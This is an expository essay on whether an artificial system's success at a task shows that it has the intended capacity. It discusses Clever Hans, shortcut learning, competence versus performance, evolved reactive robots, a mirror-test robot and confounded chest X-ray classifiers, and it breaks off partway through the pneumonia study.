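# Whether an artificial system's success shows that it has the intended cognitive capacity

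## What success does and does not show about a capacity

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to add, read, spell, keep track of the calendar and recognise musical notes. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, showed him to crowds in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and he got the answers right for some other questioners as well as for von Osten. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen people, among them a vet, a circus manager and several schoolteachers, concluded that there was no trick, which was correct even though Hans could not add.

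The horse's name now stands for the general problem that an animal, a person or a machine can succeed at a task without the ability people thought it required. The problem is common with artificial systems because their designers usually specify the result they want, through a score or a set of worked examples, and training may produce that result in a way nobody had in mind. Anyone who wants to rely on the system then needs to know what produced its success and whether that success would carry over to other conditions.

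### What Hans was doing

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst gave the explanation in *Clever Hans* (1907). He compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans could have known the total. They then repeated each sum, this time knowing the answer.

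| What Hans had to do | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the numeral on a card | 98% of 42 right | 8% of 49 right |
| Pick out a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Count the balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst attributed the few successes in the right-hand column to chance. He then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans got 89% of 56 questions right when he could still see the questioner, but only two of 35 when he certainly could not. Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort does not explain the failures.

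The cue was a movement of the head. People who had just asked Hans a question bent forward a little to watch his hoof, and he began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until Hans had reached 14, and Hans stopped there. Twenty-six tests of this kind had the same result. The cue also explained some of the behaviour that had looked most like thought. If the jerk came a moment late, Hans stopped his hoof on its way down and drew it back, so the horse seemed to be catching its own mistake.

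Keeping the answer from the horse was difficult. Pfungst gave Hans fourteen dates and asked for the day of the week, and Hans got four right. The horse's keeper was standing nearby and said he knew the days. Von Osten also supplied smaller blinders, and with these it was often impossible to tell whether Hans had looked around the edge. Hans was right in 72% of these doubtful trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see, which made sight seem irrelevant.

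### Capacities, tasks and shortcuts

Hans the horse reacted reliably, at up to three and a half metres, to movements that Pfungst's colleagues called "minimal, and often quite imperceptible". A *capacity* is something that a system can reliably do across a stated range of conditions, so reading small movements was one of Hans's capacities. The *intended capacity* is the one that designers or testers take a task to require, which here was arithmetic. *Piggy-backing* is succeeding at a task through a different capacity, because it leads to the same behaviour as the intended one in the conditions tried. For example, when the questioner knows the answer and is in plain view, a horse that watches the questioner's head taps the same number as a horse that adds.

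In machine learning, piggy-backing often takes the form of a *shortcut*, a learned rule that works on data like the training data but fails when an incidental regularity in those data no longer holds. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin 2024) describes a well-known case in which the language model BERT scored highly on tests of whether a set of premises entails a conclusion. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that three crude rules could largely account for the score. One rule was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, which would wrongly treat "the dog chased the cat" as entailing "the cat chased the dog". When McCoy and colleagues built examples on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance dropped. Piggy-backing is broader than shortcuts, since it also covers a robot that succeeds by an unintended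 route that nothing in its surroundings ever disrupts.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes a task as a particular specification of a problem, typically a mapping from inputs to outputs. The mapping gives the correct answer to each question but not how to reach it. To say anything about how a system reaches its answers, a tester has to break the task down into sub-capacities. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) does this for maze-solving. One kind of evaluation reports the percentage of mazes that a system solved. Another tries to infer the capacities behind that percentage, such as how well the system handles obstacles, how efficiently it explores, and how large a maze it can cope with. Burden prefers the second kind because a percentage depends on which mazes were in the test, whereas an estimate of the system's capacities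 should not change with the mix of easy and hard mazes. The second kind is harder to carry out, however, because nobody can observe the sub-capacities directly.

A breakdown of a capacity into steps is a hypothesis, and several breakdowns can fit the same behaviour. In the correct breakdown for the horse Clever Hans, he started tapping when the questioner leaned forward and stopped when the questioner's head went up, while the questioner did the adding and counted the taps. The more obvious breakdown, in which Hans understood the question, recalled the numbers, added them, and counted his taps until he reached the total, fits the same behaviour but is wrong.

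Von Osten thought that Hans heard the question even when the questioner only spoke it inwardly, and his tests seemed to support this. Hans got 95% of the answers wrong in 20 tests that blocked the supposed sound, with ear-muffs for instance, and every answer right in 28 tests that let it through. But when Pfungst repeated both kinds of test, Hans also answered correctly with the sound blocked, and did just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question even inwardly. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion, meaning that von Osten expected the failures and presumably caused them through the same small movements.

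Scientists sometimes wrongly conclude that a mechanism sufficient for a task is also necessary for it. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, examined visual reasoning tasks that earlier work had linked to feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones. They found that feedback might not be necessary for these tasks. If so, a system's success on them is poor evidence that it uses feedback. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, propose that evaluators ask of an artificial system, "What needs to be there for the system to do x?" For a single task, any one of several mechanisms is often enough. They recommend testing the same ability with a varied set of tasks, arguing that no single task can distinguish a general ability from skill at that task alone.

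### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, what a system is able to do, from *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics in the 1960s. A native English speaker who knows how the verb "swim" and nested clauses work may still say "I swimmed yesterday" by a slip, or lose track of a sentence with too many nested clauses because of limited working memory.

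Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies that distinction to machines, mainly to warn against reading too much into their failures. He takes research on infants as his model. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they did expect the floating object to fall. They may drop their toys only because they have poor motor control.

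Sometimes, though, the failure persists under a fairer test. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to talk, but that might have been because of the shape of their vocal tracts. So researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Since signing does not depend on the vocal tract, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence.

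A system can succeed at a task without having the intended capacity, and it can fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate this with one student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. They complain that researchers who study language models worry almost exclusively about the first case. One of their examples of the second comes from Hu and Frank, who tested whether language models track grammatical agreement. Models often did worse when asked directly whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" was the better sentence than when Hu and Frank compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. The direct question also required the models to make explicit judgments about grammar, and they were weaker at that.

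Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition does not imply that a model "knows" things as people do. It also allows a model to count as competent when it uses a procedure no human would use, which is relevant to language models that add in an unfamiliar way.

### Succeeding when it "tries"

Harding and Sharadin give a careful account of what it is for a model to have a capability, their word for roughly the same thing as a capacity. On their account, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks and do not assume that models have intentions. More precisely, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions (such as a particular phrasing of the prompt), it reliably succeeds at X across the relevant questions whenever the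 goal of doing X best explains its output.

The part about trying is meant to exclude coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries and nearly always gets them right. He may still be unable to detect a forgery. He may have seen these vases before, with their labels, and remember them. Or he may be sorting the vases by condition, and all the forgeries happen to be battered. More trials with the same vases would not reveal this, because he is reliable on them.

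They give the example of a language model that is told to output 57 whatever the question, and is then asked what 23 plus 34 is. The model correctly outputs 57, but nobody would take this as a demonstration of addition. They turn this intuition into a test by changing the input in two ways. A change that matters to addition, such as replacing 23 with 24, should change the output, while a change that doesn't, such as writing "plus" instead of the plus sign, should not. A model told to output 57 will still do so when the numbers change, so it fails the first part of the test. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 may also output 57, but its answer is likely to change when only the wording does, so it fails the second part.

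Pfungst's experiments fit this scheme fairly well. When the sum changed and the questioner could not know the total, the number of taps did not follow the sum. When the sum stayed the same and Pfungst delayed his head movement, the horse kept tapping until he moved his head. We would expect all of this if the horse's goal was to stop at the head movement, and almost none of it if the goal was to add.

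The definition is hard to apply to a system that never tries to do the task. If Hans never "tried" to add, then he never tried and failed. Harding and Sharadin recommend discarding every output that the goal does not explain and scoring the rest, which would leave nothing to score for Hans. They see part of the difficulty, since they warn against claims about a capability when the model tries on only a narrow range of questions. When a system never tries, it seems best to say that its successes are no evidence for the capacity. Concluding that the capacity is absent would take further evidence.

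Harding and Sharadin also concede that changing the input cannot distinguish two capacities that lead to the same behaviour in every condition, and that behavioural evidence always fits more than one explanation. For such cases they recommend examining and intervening on the model's internal states. But if Kevin's rule of thumb gave the right answer on every vase that exists, they would accept that he can detect forgeries and does it by a rule of thumb. Whether a success counts as coincidental therefore depends on the range of conditions considered, and a claim about a capacity is incomplete unless it specifies that range.

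### How much a pass is worth

A little probability theory makes the argument more exact. Suppose a tester starts out thinking that there is a 0.3 chance that a system has the intended capacity. Systems with the capacity pass the test 90% of the time. Systems without it pass 80% of the time, because some other route usually works. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a system has the capacity, given that it passed, is

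(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33

The pass has barely moved the estimate. Now suppose that the tester redesigns the test so that the other routes rarely work, and systems without the capacity pass only 10% of the time:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

A pass multiplies the odds that a system has the capacity by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the pass rate with the capacity divided by the pass rate without it. This ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, for the poor test and 0.9/0.1, or 9, for the good one. Even if capable systems always passed the poor test, a pass would raise the probability only to about 0.35. The value of a test therefore depends on how often systems that rely on rival capacities fail it.

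The same arithmetic applies to Hans. When the questioner knew the answer, an adding horse and a head-watching horse would both have been right nearly every time, so the ratio was close to 1 and the public demonstrations gave almost no evidence that he could add. Hans was also given 31 sums whose total nobody knew, and he got 3 right and 28 wrong. If an adding horse would get 90% of these sums right and a head-watching horse 10%, each right answer multiplies the odds on adding by 9 and each wrong answer divides them by 9. If the trials were also independent, the odds on adding fell by a factor of 9 to the power of 25.

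Adding questions does not necessarily make a weak test strong, because the results may not be independent, and for artificial systems they often aren't. Suppose that systems without the capacity pass 80% of the time because four out of five of them have a shortcut that works on every question of that type. A system with the shortcut will answer the first question correctly and then the next thousand, so the long test provides almost no more evidence of the capacity than a single question would.

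The other difficulty is that the tester has to estimate figures like the 0.8 and the 0.1. Estimating the pass rate without the capacity means thinking of rival explanations for a pass. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, point out that these can be counterintuitive for an artificial system because they would not normally apply to a person. Memorisation is the plainest example. A person who answers a hundred questions about cause and effect has almost certainly not seen the answers beforehand, but a language model may well have. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised one standard set of such questions. The same test can therefore have a high likelihood ratio for people and a low one for models. The 1904 commission had made a related mistake when it considered deliberate signals and ruled them out, but the actual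 signals were involuntary.

### Absent, unused or overridden

Establishing that a system succeeded by means other than the intended capacity does not show that the system lacks that capacity. The capacity may be absent, but it may also be present and unused because nothing on that occasion required it, or active but overridden by another process that determines what the system does.

Hans is a fair example of a missing capacity. In the trials where nobody knew the answer, he could only be right by adding, and he was wrong nearly every time. He was also wrong about how many balls he could see in front of him, so his errors were not limited to hard questions.

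The model that outputs 57 because it was instructed to is a different case. A model that adds flawlessly would give the same answer to the same prompt, because the instruction makes addition unnecessary. The tester can find out whether the first model can add by removing the instruction and asking for the sum. In general, a system should use a capacity it has once the easier method is unavailable and there is some reason to use that capacity.

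An overridden capacity is harder to detect. Millière and Rathkopf describe "mechanistic interference" in a small neural network that learns modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Early in training, the network memorises the sums it has seen. Later it develops a general procedure that would work for any pair of numbers, but the memorised answers interfere with it, so the network still does badly on new sums until further training removes them. During that period, a tester who varied only the questions might well conclude that the network lacked the capacity to add. Researchers found the general procedure by examining the network's internal workings. A robot arm presents the same difficulty when what its camera shows overrides its ability to match words to objects (see "Robot arms that appear to follow written instructions").

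## Evolved robots that recognise no objects and carry no map

Showing that an artificial system lacks a capacity is usually hard, because there is too much inside it to inspect. Some small robots of the 1990s are an exception. Their whole control system is a few connections between sensors and wheels, too simple to store a map or memories, yet they succeed at tasks that seem to need one or the other.

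The designers of most of these robots used *evolutionary robotics*, a method that resembles selective breeding, instead of writing the control systems themselves. A computer generates many random controllers, each one gets a score based only on how well the robot does the task, and slightly altered copies of the best ones form the next generation.

### Staying near a cylinder

In *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System*, the roboticist Stefano Nolfi describes robots that he evolved to find a small cylinder and stay close to it. He used the Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot about 5 cm across, with eight infrared sensors that detect nearby obstacles. The cylinder stood at a random spot in a walled arena measuring 60 by 35 cm. Nolfi writes that, from an observer's point of view, the robot has to explore until it meets an obstacle, work out whether it is a wall or the cylinder,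 and then avoid the wall or approach the cylinder.

The intended capacity is telling walls from cylinders, which is hard because the sensors reach only about 5 cm and the readings near a wall largely overlap with those near a cylinder. *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents* (Pfeifer and Scheier, 1998) describes how Nolfi measured the difficulty. He put the robot in front of each object, recorded six of its sensors at 180 orientations and 20 distances, and trained neural networks to output 0 for a wall and 1 for a cylinder. Networks with no hidden units, meaning no layer between input and output, classified 22% of the readings correctly. Networks with four hidden units classified about 35% correctly, and adding four more units did not help.

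Guessing between two categories would give 50%, so "right" must have meant something stricter, perhaps an output close enough to 0 or 1. Pfeifer and Scheier do not state the criterion. The figures also include positions from which the robot could hardly sense the object, such as when it was facing away. The networks succeeded only when the object was within 32 mm and no more than 120 degrees to either side, and even then they failed at some very close positions. The percentages themselves therefore mean little, but they support the conclusion that from many positions a single reading is not enough to tell which object is there.

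Nolfi then evolved networks for the task, starting with 100 random ones. Each network controlled the robot for five runs of 500 actions, and its score was the number of steps the robot spent within 8 cm of the cylinder. Nolfi copied the best 20 networks five times each, with random mutations, and repeated the process for 100 generations. He did this in a simulation that used the real sensor recordings, then tested the evolved networks on a physical robot. The networks without hidden units did better on average than the larger ones, though Nolfi pointed out that this might only be because evolution had fewer connections to adjust.

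Every time he repeated the experiment, the robots ended up doing much the same thing. They drove forward, turned away from walls, and rocked back and forth and from side to side when they came to the cylinder. Nolfi summarises their controllers as four rules:

- Move forward when the front sensors detect nothing.
- Move back when the front sensors detect something.
- Turn left when the right-hand sensors detect something.
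- Turn right when the left-hand sensors detect something.

The rules are the same for walls and cylinders, but a turn has different consequences at each. Near a cylinder, a left turn leads to a reading that triggers a right turn, and the right turn leads to a reading that triggers a left turn. The robot keeps alternating and stays where it is. Nolfi calls this a *behavioural attractor*. Near a wall, a left turn leads to a reading that triggers another left turn. The robot keeps turning the same way until nothing is in front of it, then drives off.

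The exact strength of each response matters because small differences in how sharply the robot turns add up over time and can prevent it from settling at the cylinder. The four rules don't specify these strengths, and Nolfi thinks an observer could hardly predict the behaviour even from a complete description of the robot and the arena.

A little notation makes it clear where the difference between the objects comes in. Let *s* be the sensor reading at one moment, *m* the speeds of the two wheels, *x* the robot's position and *o* the kind of object nearby. Then

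m(t) = f(s(t))

s(t+1) = g(x(t), m(t), o)

The function *f* is the controller, and *g* stands for the body and the physical world. The kind of object appears only in *g*. Since the controller has no memory, it must respond the same way to identical readings, whether they come from a wall or a cylinder.

Nolfi's data count against the possibility that the robot moved to a spot where the reading was unambiguous and recognised the cylinder from there. Pfeifer and Scheier reproduce a plot that overlays a typical evolved robot's positions beside the cylinder on the positions from which the simplest trained network could identify it. The robot kept to a small region, which included positions where the network had failed. Nolfi therefore writes in *Evolving Emergent Behaviours* that the robots "do not solve the problem by discriminating" the two objects.

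Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots*, describe another Khepera, this one with a gripper and evolved to pick up ping-pong balls. Its front sensors were too coarse to distinguish a ball from a wall. The best robots drove backwards until they detected something, then rotated on the spot to face it, which swept the object across several neighbouring sensors. The combined readings differed for balls and walls, and the robot either picked up the ball or resumed driving backwards. This robot seems able to tell balls from walls, since it creates a reading that identifies the object and acts on it. The cylinder robot also makes up for poor sensors by moving, but it never needs such a reading.

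### Heaps of cubes

Maris and te Boekhorst built simple robots, the Didabots, that collected styrofoam cubes into heaps. They published the experiments in 1996, and Pfeifer and Scheier retell them. The cubes started scattered at random around an arena. After about 20 minutes, most were in a few clusters and the rest were along the walls. Someone who saw only the result would probably think the robots had found the cubes, carried them and chosen where to put them down.

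Each Didabot had a single rule for avoiding obstacles, which was to turn right if something was on the left and left if something was on the right. Its two infrared sensors pointed to the sides, so a robot that met a cube head-on did not detect it and pushed it along. When another cube came close enough on one side to trigger a turn, the robot veered off and left its cube beside the other one. Two cubes together were more likely to stop the next robot, so small heaps grew.

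With the same neural network but the sensors at the front, the robots avoided the cubes most of the time and built no heaps. This is a good counterfactual test because the two explanations predict opposite results. Detecting the cubes in front would have helped a robot that was trying to gather them, but a robot that merely avoids obstacles can build heaps only if it has a blind spot there.

The University of Sheffield's *Clustering objects with robots that do not compute* later took the simplification further. Each robot has one sensor, which detects whether an object or another robot is straight ahead but not how far away it is. The robots cannot store earlier readings or do arithmetic. The researchers evolved the controllers in a physics simulation and then ran them on real robots. In ten trials with five robots and 20 objects, an average of 86.5% of the objects were in one cluster after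 ten minutes.

The Sheffield researchers also tested whether the robots would do better if their sensors could distinguish objects from other robots. They did significantly better, but they could still cluster the objects without this ability. A good cluster therefore doesn't show that the robots can tell objects from other robots.

### Rats and robots in a rectangular room

The next robots have more bearing on theories of the mind than heaps of styrofoam do, because they matched the behaviour of rats in an experiment that psychologists had taken as evidence of an inner representation of space.

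Cheng and Newcombe review these experiments, which began with Cheng's doctoral work, in *Geometry, Features, and Orientation in Vertebrate Animals*. Cheng showed a rat some food at a random place in a rectangular box of 120 by 60 cm. The rat ate part of it, then spent 90 seconds outside the room while Cheng buried the rest at the same place in an identical box turned to a random orientation. The rats often dug in the right place, but they also often dug in the diagonally opposite place, which matches the right one when the box is rotated by 180 degrees. Researchers call this a *rotational error*. When Margules and Gallistel repeated the experiment and disoriented the rats during the delay, the rats made about as many rotational errors as correct choices.

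The two places are equivalent in a plain rectangle, because if the correct corner has a long wall to its left and a short wall to its right, so does the diagonally opposite corner. But the corner panels in Cheng's box had different textures and two of the corners gave off smells, so a rat that used these cues could have told the two places apart. Rats that confused them seemed to have relied on the shape of the box and ignored the rest. Some psychologists concluded that the brain has a "geometric module", which represents the shape of the surroundings.

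Orazio Miglino and Henrik Lund tested whether a robot with no such representation would make the same errors. LibreTexts' *Reorientation without Representation* reports that they evolved Khepera robots in a featureless rectangular arena and scored them by how close they came to a goal corner. After 30 generations, the best controller took the robot to the goal in 41% of trials from eight starting positions, and to the opposite corner in another 41%. The pattern was very similar to that of rats.

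The controller consisted only of weighted connections from sensors to motors. While no wall was in range, these made the robot drive in a gentle curve to the left. From all eight starting positions, this curve led to a long wall rather than a short one. The robot then turned left and followed the wall until it stopped in a corner, which was nearly always either the goal or the corner opposite. The robot used the room's shape without storing anything about it. A later paper by the same researchers, *Do rats need euclidean cognitive maps of the environmental shape?* (2001), asks whether rats need to store it either.

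Miglino and Lund's robots did worse in an arena that was even slightly larger or smaller, since the curve no longer reliably met a long wall. Nolfi then evolved robots for 500 generations in arenas of various sizes, and these coped with the changes, again without any internal record of the shape. They drove forward until they got into a corner, then turned until they were at 45 degrees to one of its walls. From there, a wall on the robot's left was always a long one and a wall on its right always a short one, so it could turn and follow the long wall. In effect the robot measured the walls by moving, since a sensor reading that would be uninformative by itself can indicate something about the room if the agent has always just done the same thing. *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents* (Nolfi, 2002) lists this among the ways an agent without internal states can solve such problems.

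A robot can produce much of the pattern without being evolved. Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson built a Lego robot called antiSLAM, a play on SLAM, a standard technique for building a map while navigating by it. AntiSLAM slows down near obstacles, turns when it gets stuck, keeps closer to walls on its right, and heads for light. It reliably found the correct corner when a lamp marked it, and made rotational errors when there was no lamp. When the lamp was in the wrong corner, the robot divided its choices between shape and light much as animals do.

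### What the robots imply about rats

Floreano and Urzelai think their results don't show that rats find their way as these robots do, only that the behaviour has at least one other explanation. This seems right, and it is still important because rotational errors had looked like a distinctive sign that an animal consults a representation of shape. After these experiments, the errors alone could no longer establish that.

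There is also good evidence that rats do something different from the robots. In Cheng's first experiment the food was in a new place on each trial, and the rat had to go back to a place it had seen once. It must have carried some memory of that place through the 90 seconds outside. The robots reproduced the rats' errors, but Miglino and Lund's robot could not have done this task. Its goal stayed the same for 30 generations, and its leftward curve would lead it to the same two corners wherever the food was.

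Rat brains provide another kind of evidence, which the robots cannot provide because they have no comparable part to damage or record from. Cheng and Newcombe report that damage to the hippocampus makes rats worse at choosing the geometrically correct corners. Cells in the hippocampus also fire when a rat is at a particular place, and if an experimenter stretches the box, the firing shifts in ways that depend on the distances to the walls.

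Other species have passed tests that Miglino and Lund's robots would probably have failed. Pigeons that had learned a corner in one rectangular arena then searched a smaller one, whose long walls were only as long as the short walls of the original. They chose the corners that were correct for the shape. Nolfi's later robots might well have passed this test too. Chicks learned to look for food in the middle of a square, far from where a wall-following robot would end up.

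The route an animal takes may be more informative than where it ends up. A robot that depends on walls has to travel along them, whereas an animal that remembers the place could head straight there. Young children rarely look at the other corners before walking to the one where they think a toy is hidden. Dawson and colleagues concluded from watching antiSLAM that paths were crucial, but experimenters seldom report them.

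None of this shows that rats have a full map. Cheng and Newcombe themselves argue that rats represent far less than the whole shape of a room. *Non Euclidean navigation*, a later review, found the evidence for accurate metric maps in people and other animals unpersuasive. It proposes that spatial knowledge is more like a network of known paths with some local information about distances, which would be less than a complete map but more than no memory at all.

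### Building a robot for the mirror test

The methods described so far evolved, but engineers can also design a system for one particular test. In the mirror test, published in 1970, Gordon Gallup put red dye on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees, who later looked in a mirror and touched the marks on their own heads. Some researchers think that an animal needs social understanding to recognise its reflection, because it must have an idea of how it looks to others. Other researchers think it only has to notice that the image moves when it does.

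In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) built the second idea into Nico, a robot with a humanoid head, torso and arm. Nico compared three hypotheses about each moving region in its camera image: that it was part of Nico, another animate being, or an inanimate object. Nico first watched its own arm for four minutes without a mirror and learned that the arm appeared to move in 73% of the moments when its motors were running and 11% when they were not. Inanimate objects appeared to move 2% of the time.

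These figures explain why Nico decided so quickly. If its motors are running and the image in the mirror moves, that single observation multiplies the odds of "self" over "inanimate" by 0.73/0.02, or about 37. Nico started with a probability of 0.1 for "self" and 0.8 for "inanimate", so the odds go from 8 to 1 against "self" to more than 4 to 1 in favour. It made about nine observations a second. In 20 repetitions, Nico consistently labelled its reflection "self" after one complete arm movement, and it judged an experimenter to be another animate being.

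Gold and Scassellati wanted to show that matching movements was enough for recognising a reflection. They did not test Nico with dye marks or present it as self-aware. B. F. Skinner and his colleagues had made a similar point much earlier with pigeons, as Nautilus' *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness?* (2014) recounts. After ten days of training with food rewards, three pigeons used a mirror to find blue dots on their own chests and pecked at them. Gallup objected that his chimpanzees had begun to explore their bodies in the mirror spontaneously, before anyone marked them. His reply is sensible, but in making it he concedes that touching the mark is not enough and that how the animal came to do it also matters.

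### The simplest system that passes

These experiments suggest a way to check a test before relying on it. The tester builds the simplest system that clearly lacks the intended capacity and sees whether it passes. Pfungst had to experiment on Clever Hans to show what the horse was doing, but this check can reveal a weakness in a test before the animal or machine of interest takes it.

The baseline also helps testers estimate how often systems without the capacity will pass. Take again the test with a likelihood ratio of 9, and suppose that its 10% pass rate for systems without the capacity was only a guess. Then somebody builds a baseline that lacks the capacity and passes 90% of the time, as often as systems that have it. How far the ratio falls depends on how likely a system without the capacity is to work like the baseline. If 80% of them do, their overall pass rate is

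0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and the ratio drops to about 1.2. If only 5% do, the pass rate is 0.14 and the ratio is still about 6.4. The figures are invented, but they show why Miglino and Lund's result is a more serious problem for claims about other evolved robots than for claims about rats. A robot selected for reaching a corner may easily have evolved to curve left, and we have independent reasons to think that rats do not find food that way.

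The method works best when the baseline is simple enough that it clearly lacks the capacity in question. A robot whose sensors connect directly to its wheels, for example, clearly has no memory or map. A large neural network would be a weaker baseline, because it might have acquired the capacity without its designers noticing.

A baseline is also much more informative when it passes than when it fails. Nolfi's robots succeeded in arenas of a different size without a representation of shape, though the earlier failure of Miglino and Lund's robots there might have suggested that one was required. Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo likewise studied memoryless controllers on tasks that seem to need internal states, including an orientation task with inverted sensory input. They found that common intuitions about the limits of such controllers are unreliable. In their view, a controller with no memory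 can still benefit from the agent's recent history, for example because the agent's current position and orientation depend on what it did before.

Researchers still build baselines of this kind. *Visuospatial navigation from the bottom-up* (2024) studies simulated agents whose simplest form of vision registers which wall is in view and at what angle, but not its distance. Researchers could also apply this approach to tests designed for infants, such as those for object permanence (see "Inferring object permanence from a pattern of successes and failures").

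### Does the robot and its arena have the capacity?

Nolfi says that his robot does not discriminate between the objects, but he also describes its behaviour as an object-categorisation skill that emerges from the interaction of controller, body and surroundings. He sees no contradiction, because he thinks that such skills cannot be traced to any one of the three. If he is right, it would be a mistake to look for the category inside the network.

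Nolfi's clearest illustration is a walking machine that Tad McGeer simulated in 1990. It has two legs with knees and walks down a four-degree slope without a motor or controller. McGeer chose the length and mass of the legs and the size of the feet so that gravity and the impact of each step would produce the next one. It would be odd to deny that the machine walks just because no part of it contains a plan for walking. Nolfi thinks categorising can work the same way.

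Whether the comparison holds depends on what counts as categorising. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception* defines categorical perception as sorting continuous sensory signals into discrete categories whose members resemble one another more than they resemble members of other categories. Nothing in the cylinder robot's network sorts signals in this way, although the robot does behave in two distinct ways, reliably staying at cylinders and leaving walls. It can therefore tell walls from cylinders in the sense of behaving differently towards them, but not in the sense of having information about which is which that could guide some other action.

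Nolfi seems right that a robot and its surroundings can have a capacity together, but then anyone who attributes that capacity must include the surroundings in the stated range of conditions. Pfeifer and Scheier make a related point with Herbert Simon's example of an ant on a beach. The ant's path is complicated because it avoids pebbles and puddles. An ant a hundred times larger that followed the same rules would walk nearly straight. Saying that the ant follows a complicated path is therefore true for an ant of a certain size on a certain kind of beach, but it describes poorly what the ant can do in general.

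The same kind of test would work for the cylinder robot. The wider a cylinder is, the more its side resembles a flat wall, so at some width the robot should stop rocking in front of it and drive away. The robot might also stay in front of a short, flat board, as it does with a cylinder. Either result would suggest that the robot responds to how far an object extends rather than to whether it is round, and the width at which its behaviour changed would mark one limit of the capacity. Moving the sensors, as with the Didabots, would show how much the behaviour depends on the robot's body, and curving the walls or adding clutter to the arena would show how much it depends on the room.

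It would be harder for the robot to switch on a lamp beside cylinders and leave it off beside walls. The evolved network could not do this reliably from positions where both give the same readings. A robot with some memory might manage it. Nolfi describes a robot with a little memory that he and Gigliotta evolved to drive laps of a small maze and switch on an output whenever it returned to a place where it had earlier found a black disk. Two internal neurons changed slowly as it drove, and their combined state came to correspond to its location. Unlike Miglino and Lund's robots, this one had an internal record of where it was, although the record depended on the robot continuing to drive the same laps.

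Nolfi (2017), in *Category formation in self-organizing embodied agents*, uses the term "action-mediated categories" for internal states that carry information about the surroundings because of what the agent has been doing. A cylinder robot could acquire one if it had a neuron that registered the robot's rocking. The robot rocks at cylinders but not at walls, so the neuron could control the lamp. That robot would be able to tell cylinders from walls in the stronger sense, at least for objects of the sizes it had been tested on.

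## Medical image models that succeed without reading the disease

Nolfi could summarise his cylinder robot's controller in four rules, but nobody can do that for a modern network that classifies X-rays. One network discussed below has almost seven million adjustable parameters, and reading them would not reveal whether it responds to diseased lungs or to something else in the picture. Researchers have had to find out by experiment. In some well-known cases, a network with an excellent score relied heavily on traces of the hospital or the equipment that produced the image. More recent models can often answer questions about a medical image without receiving it.

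### When the hospital gives the answer away

Developers train a classifier on X-rays labelled as showing a disease or not. The intended capacity is detecting the visible signs of that disease. To get enough examples, developers often combine X-rays from several hospitals. If most of the sick patients come from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another, the hospital becomes a *confound*, a feature that accompanies the disease in the data without being a sign of it.

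Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays, each from a different patient. At A, 900 of the patients have pneumonia, and at B, 100 do. A network that recognises only the hospital can label every image from A "pneumonia" and every image from B "healthy", and be right 90% of the time. Another network examines the lungs and correctly classifies 80% of the sick patients and 80% of the healthy ones. Its accuracy is lower, so training would favour the network that ignores the lungs.

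Using both kinds of information would not improve the yes-or-no answers. At A, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of pneumonia before anyone looks at the lungs. Clear-looking lungs are four times as common in healthy patients as in sick ones, so they reduce the odds to 9 to 4, and "pneumonia" is still the better bet. Likewise, "healthy" is the better bet at B even when the lungs look infected. A network could therefore have learned to read lungs and still give the same answers as one that had learned only to recognise hospitals, because the hospital information would override what it read in the lungs.

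Now suppose hospital C tests both networks. Half its patients have pneumonia, and its images look like those from B. The network that recognises hospitals labels every patient healthy, so it is right half the time and misses every case of pneumonia. The network that examines lungs is still right 80% of the time.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied this problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the software that labelled them also used a looser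 criterion for pneumonia.

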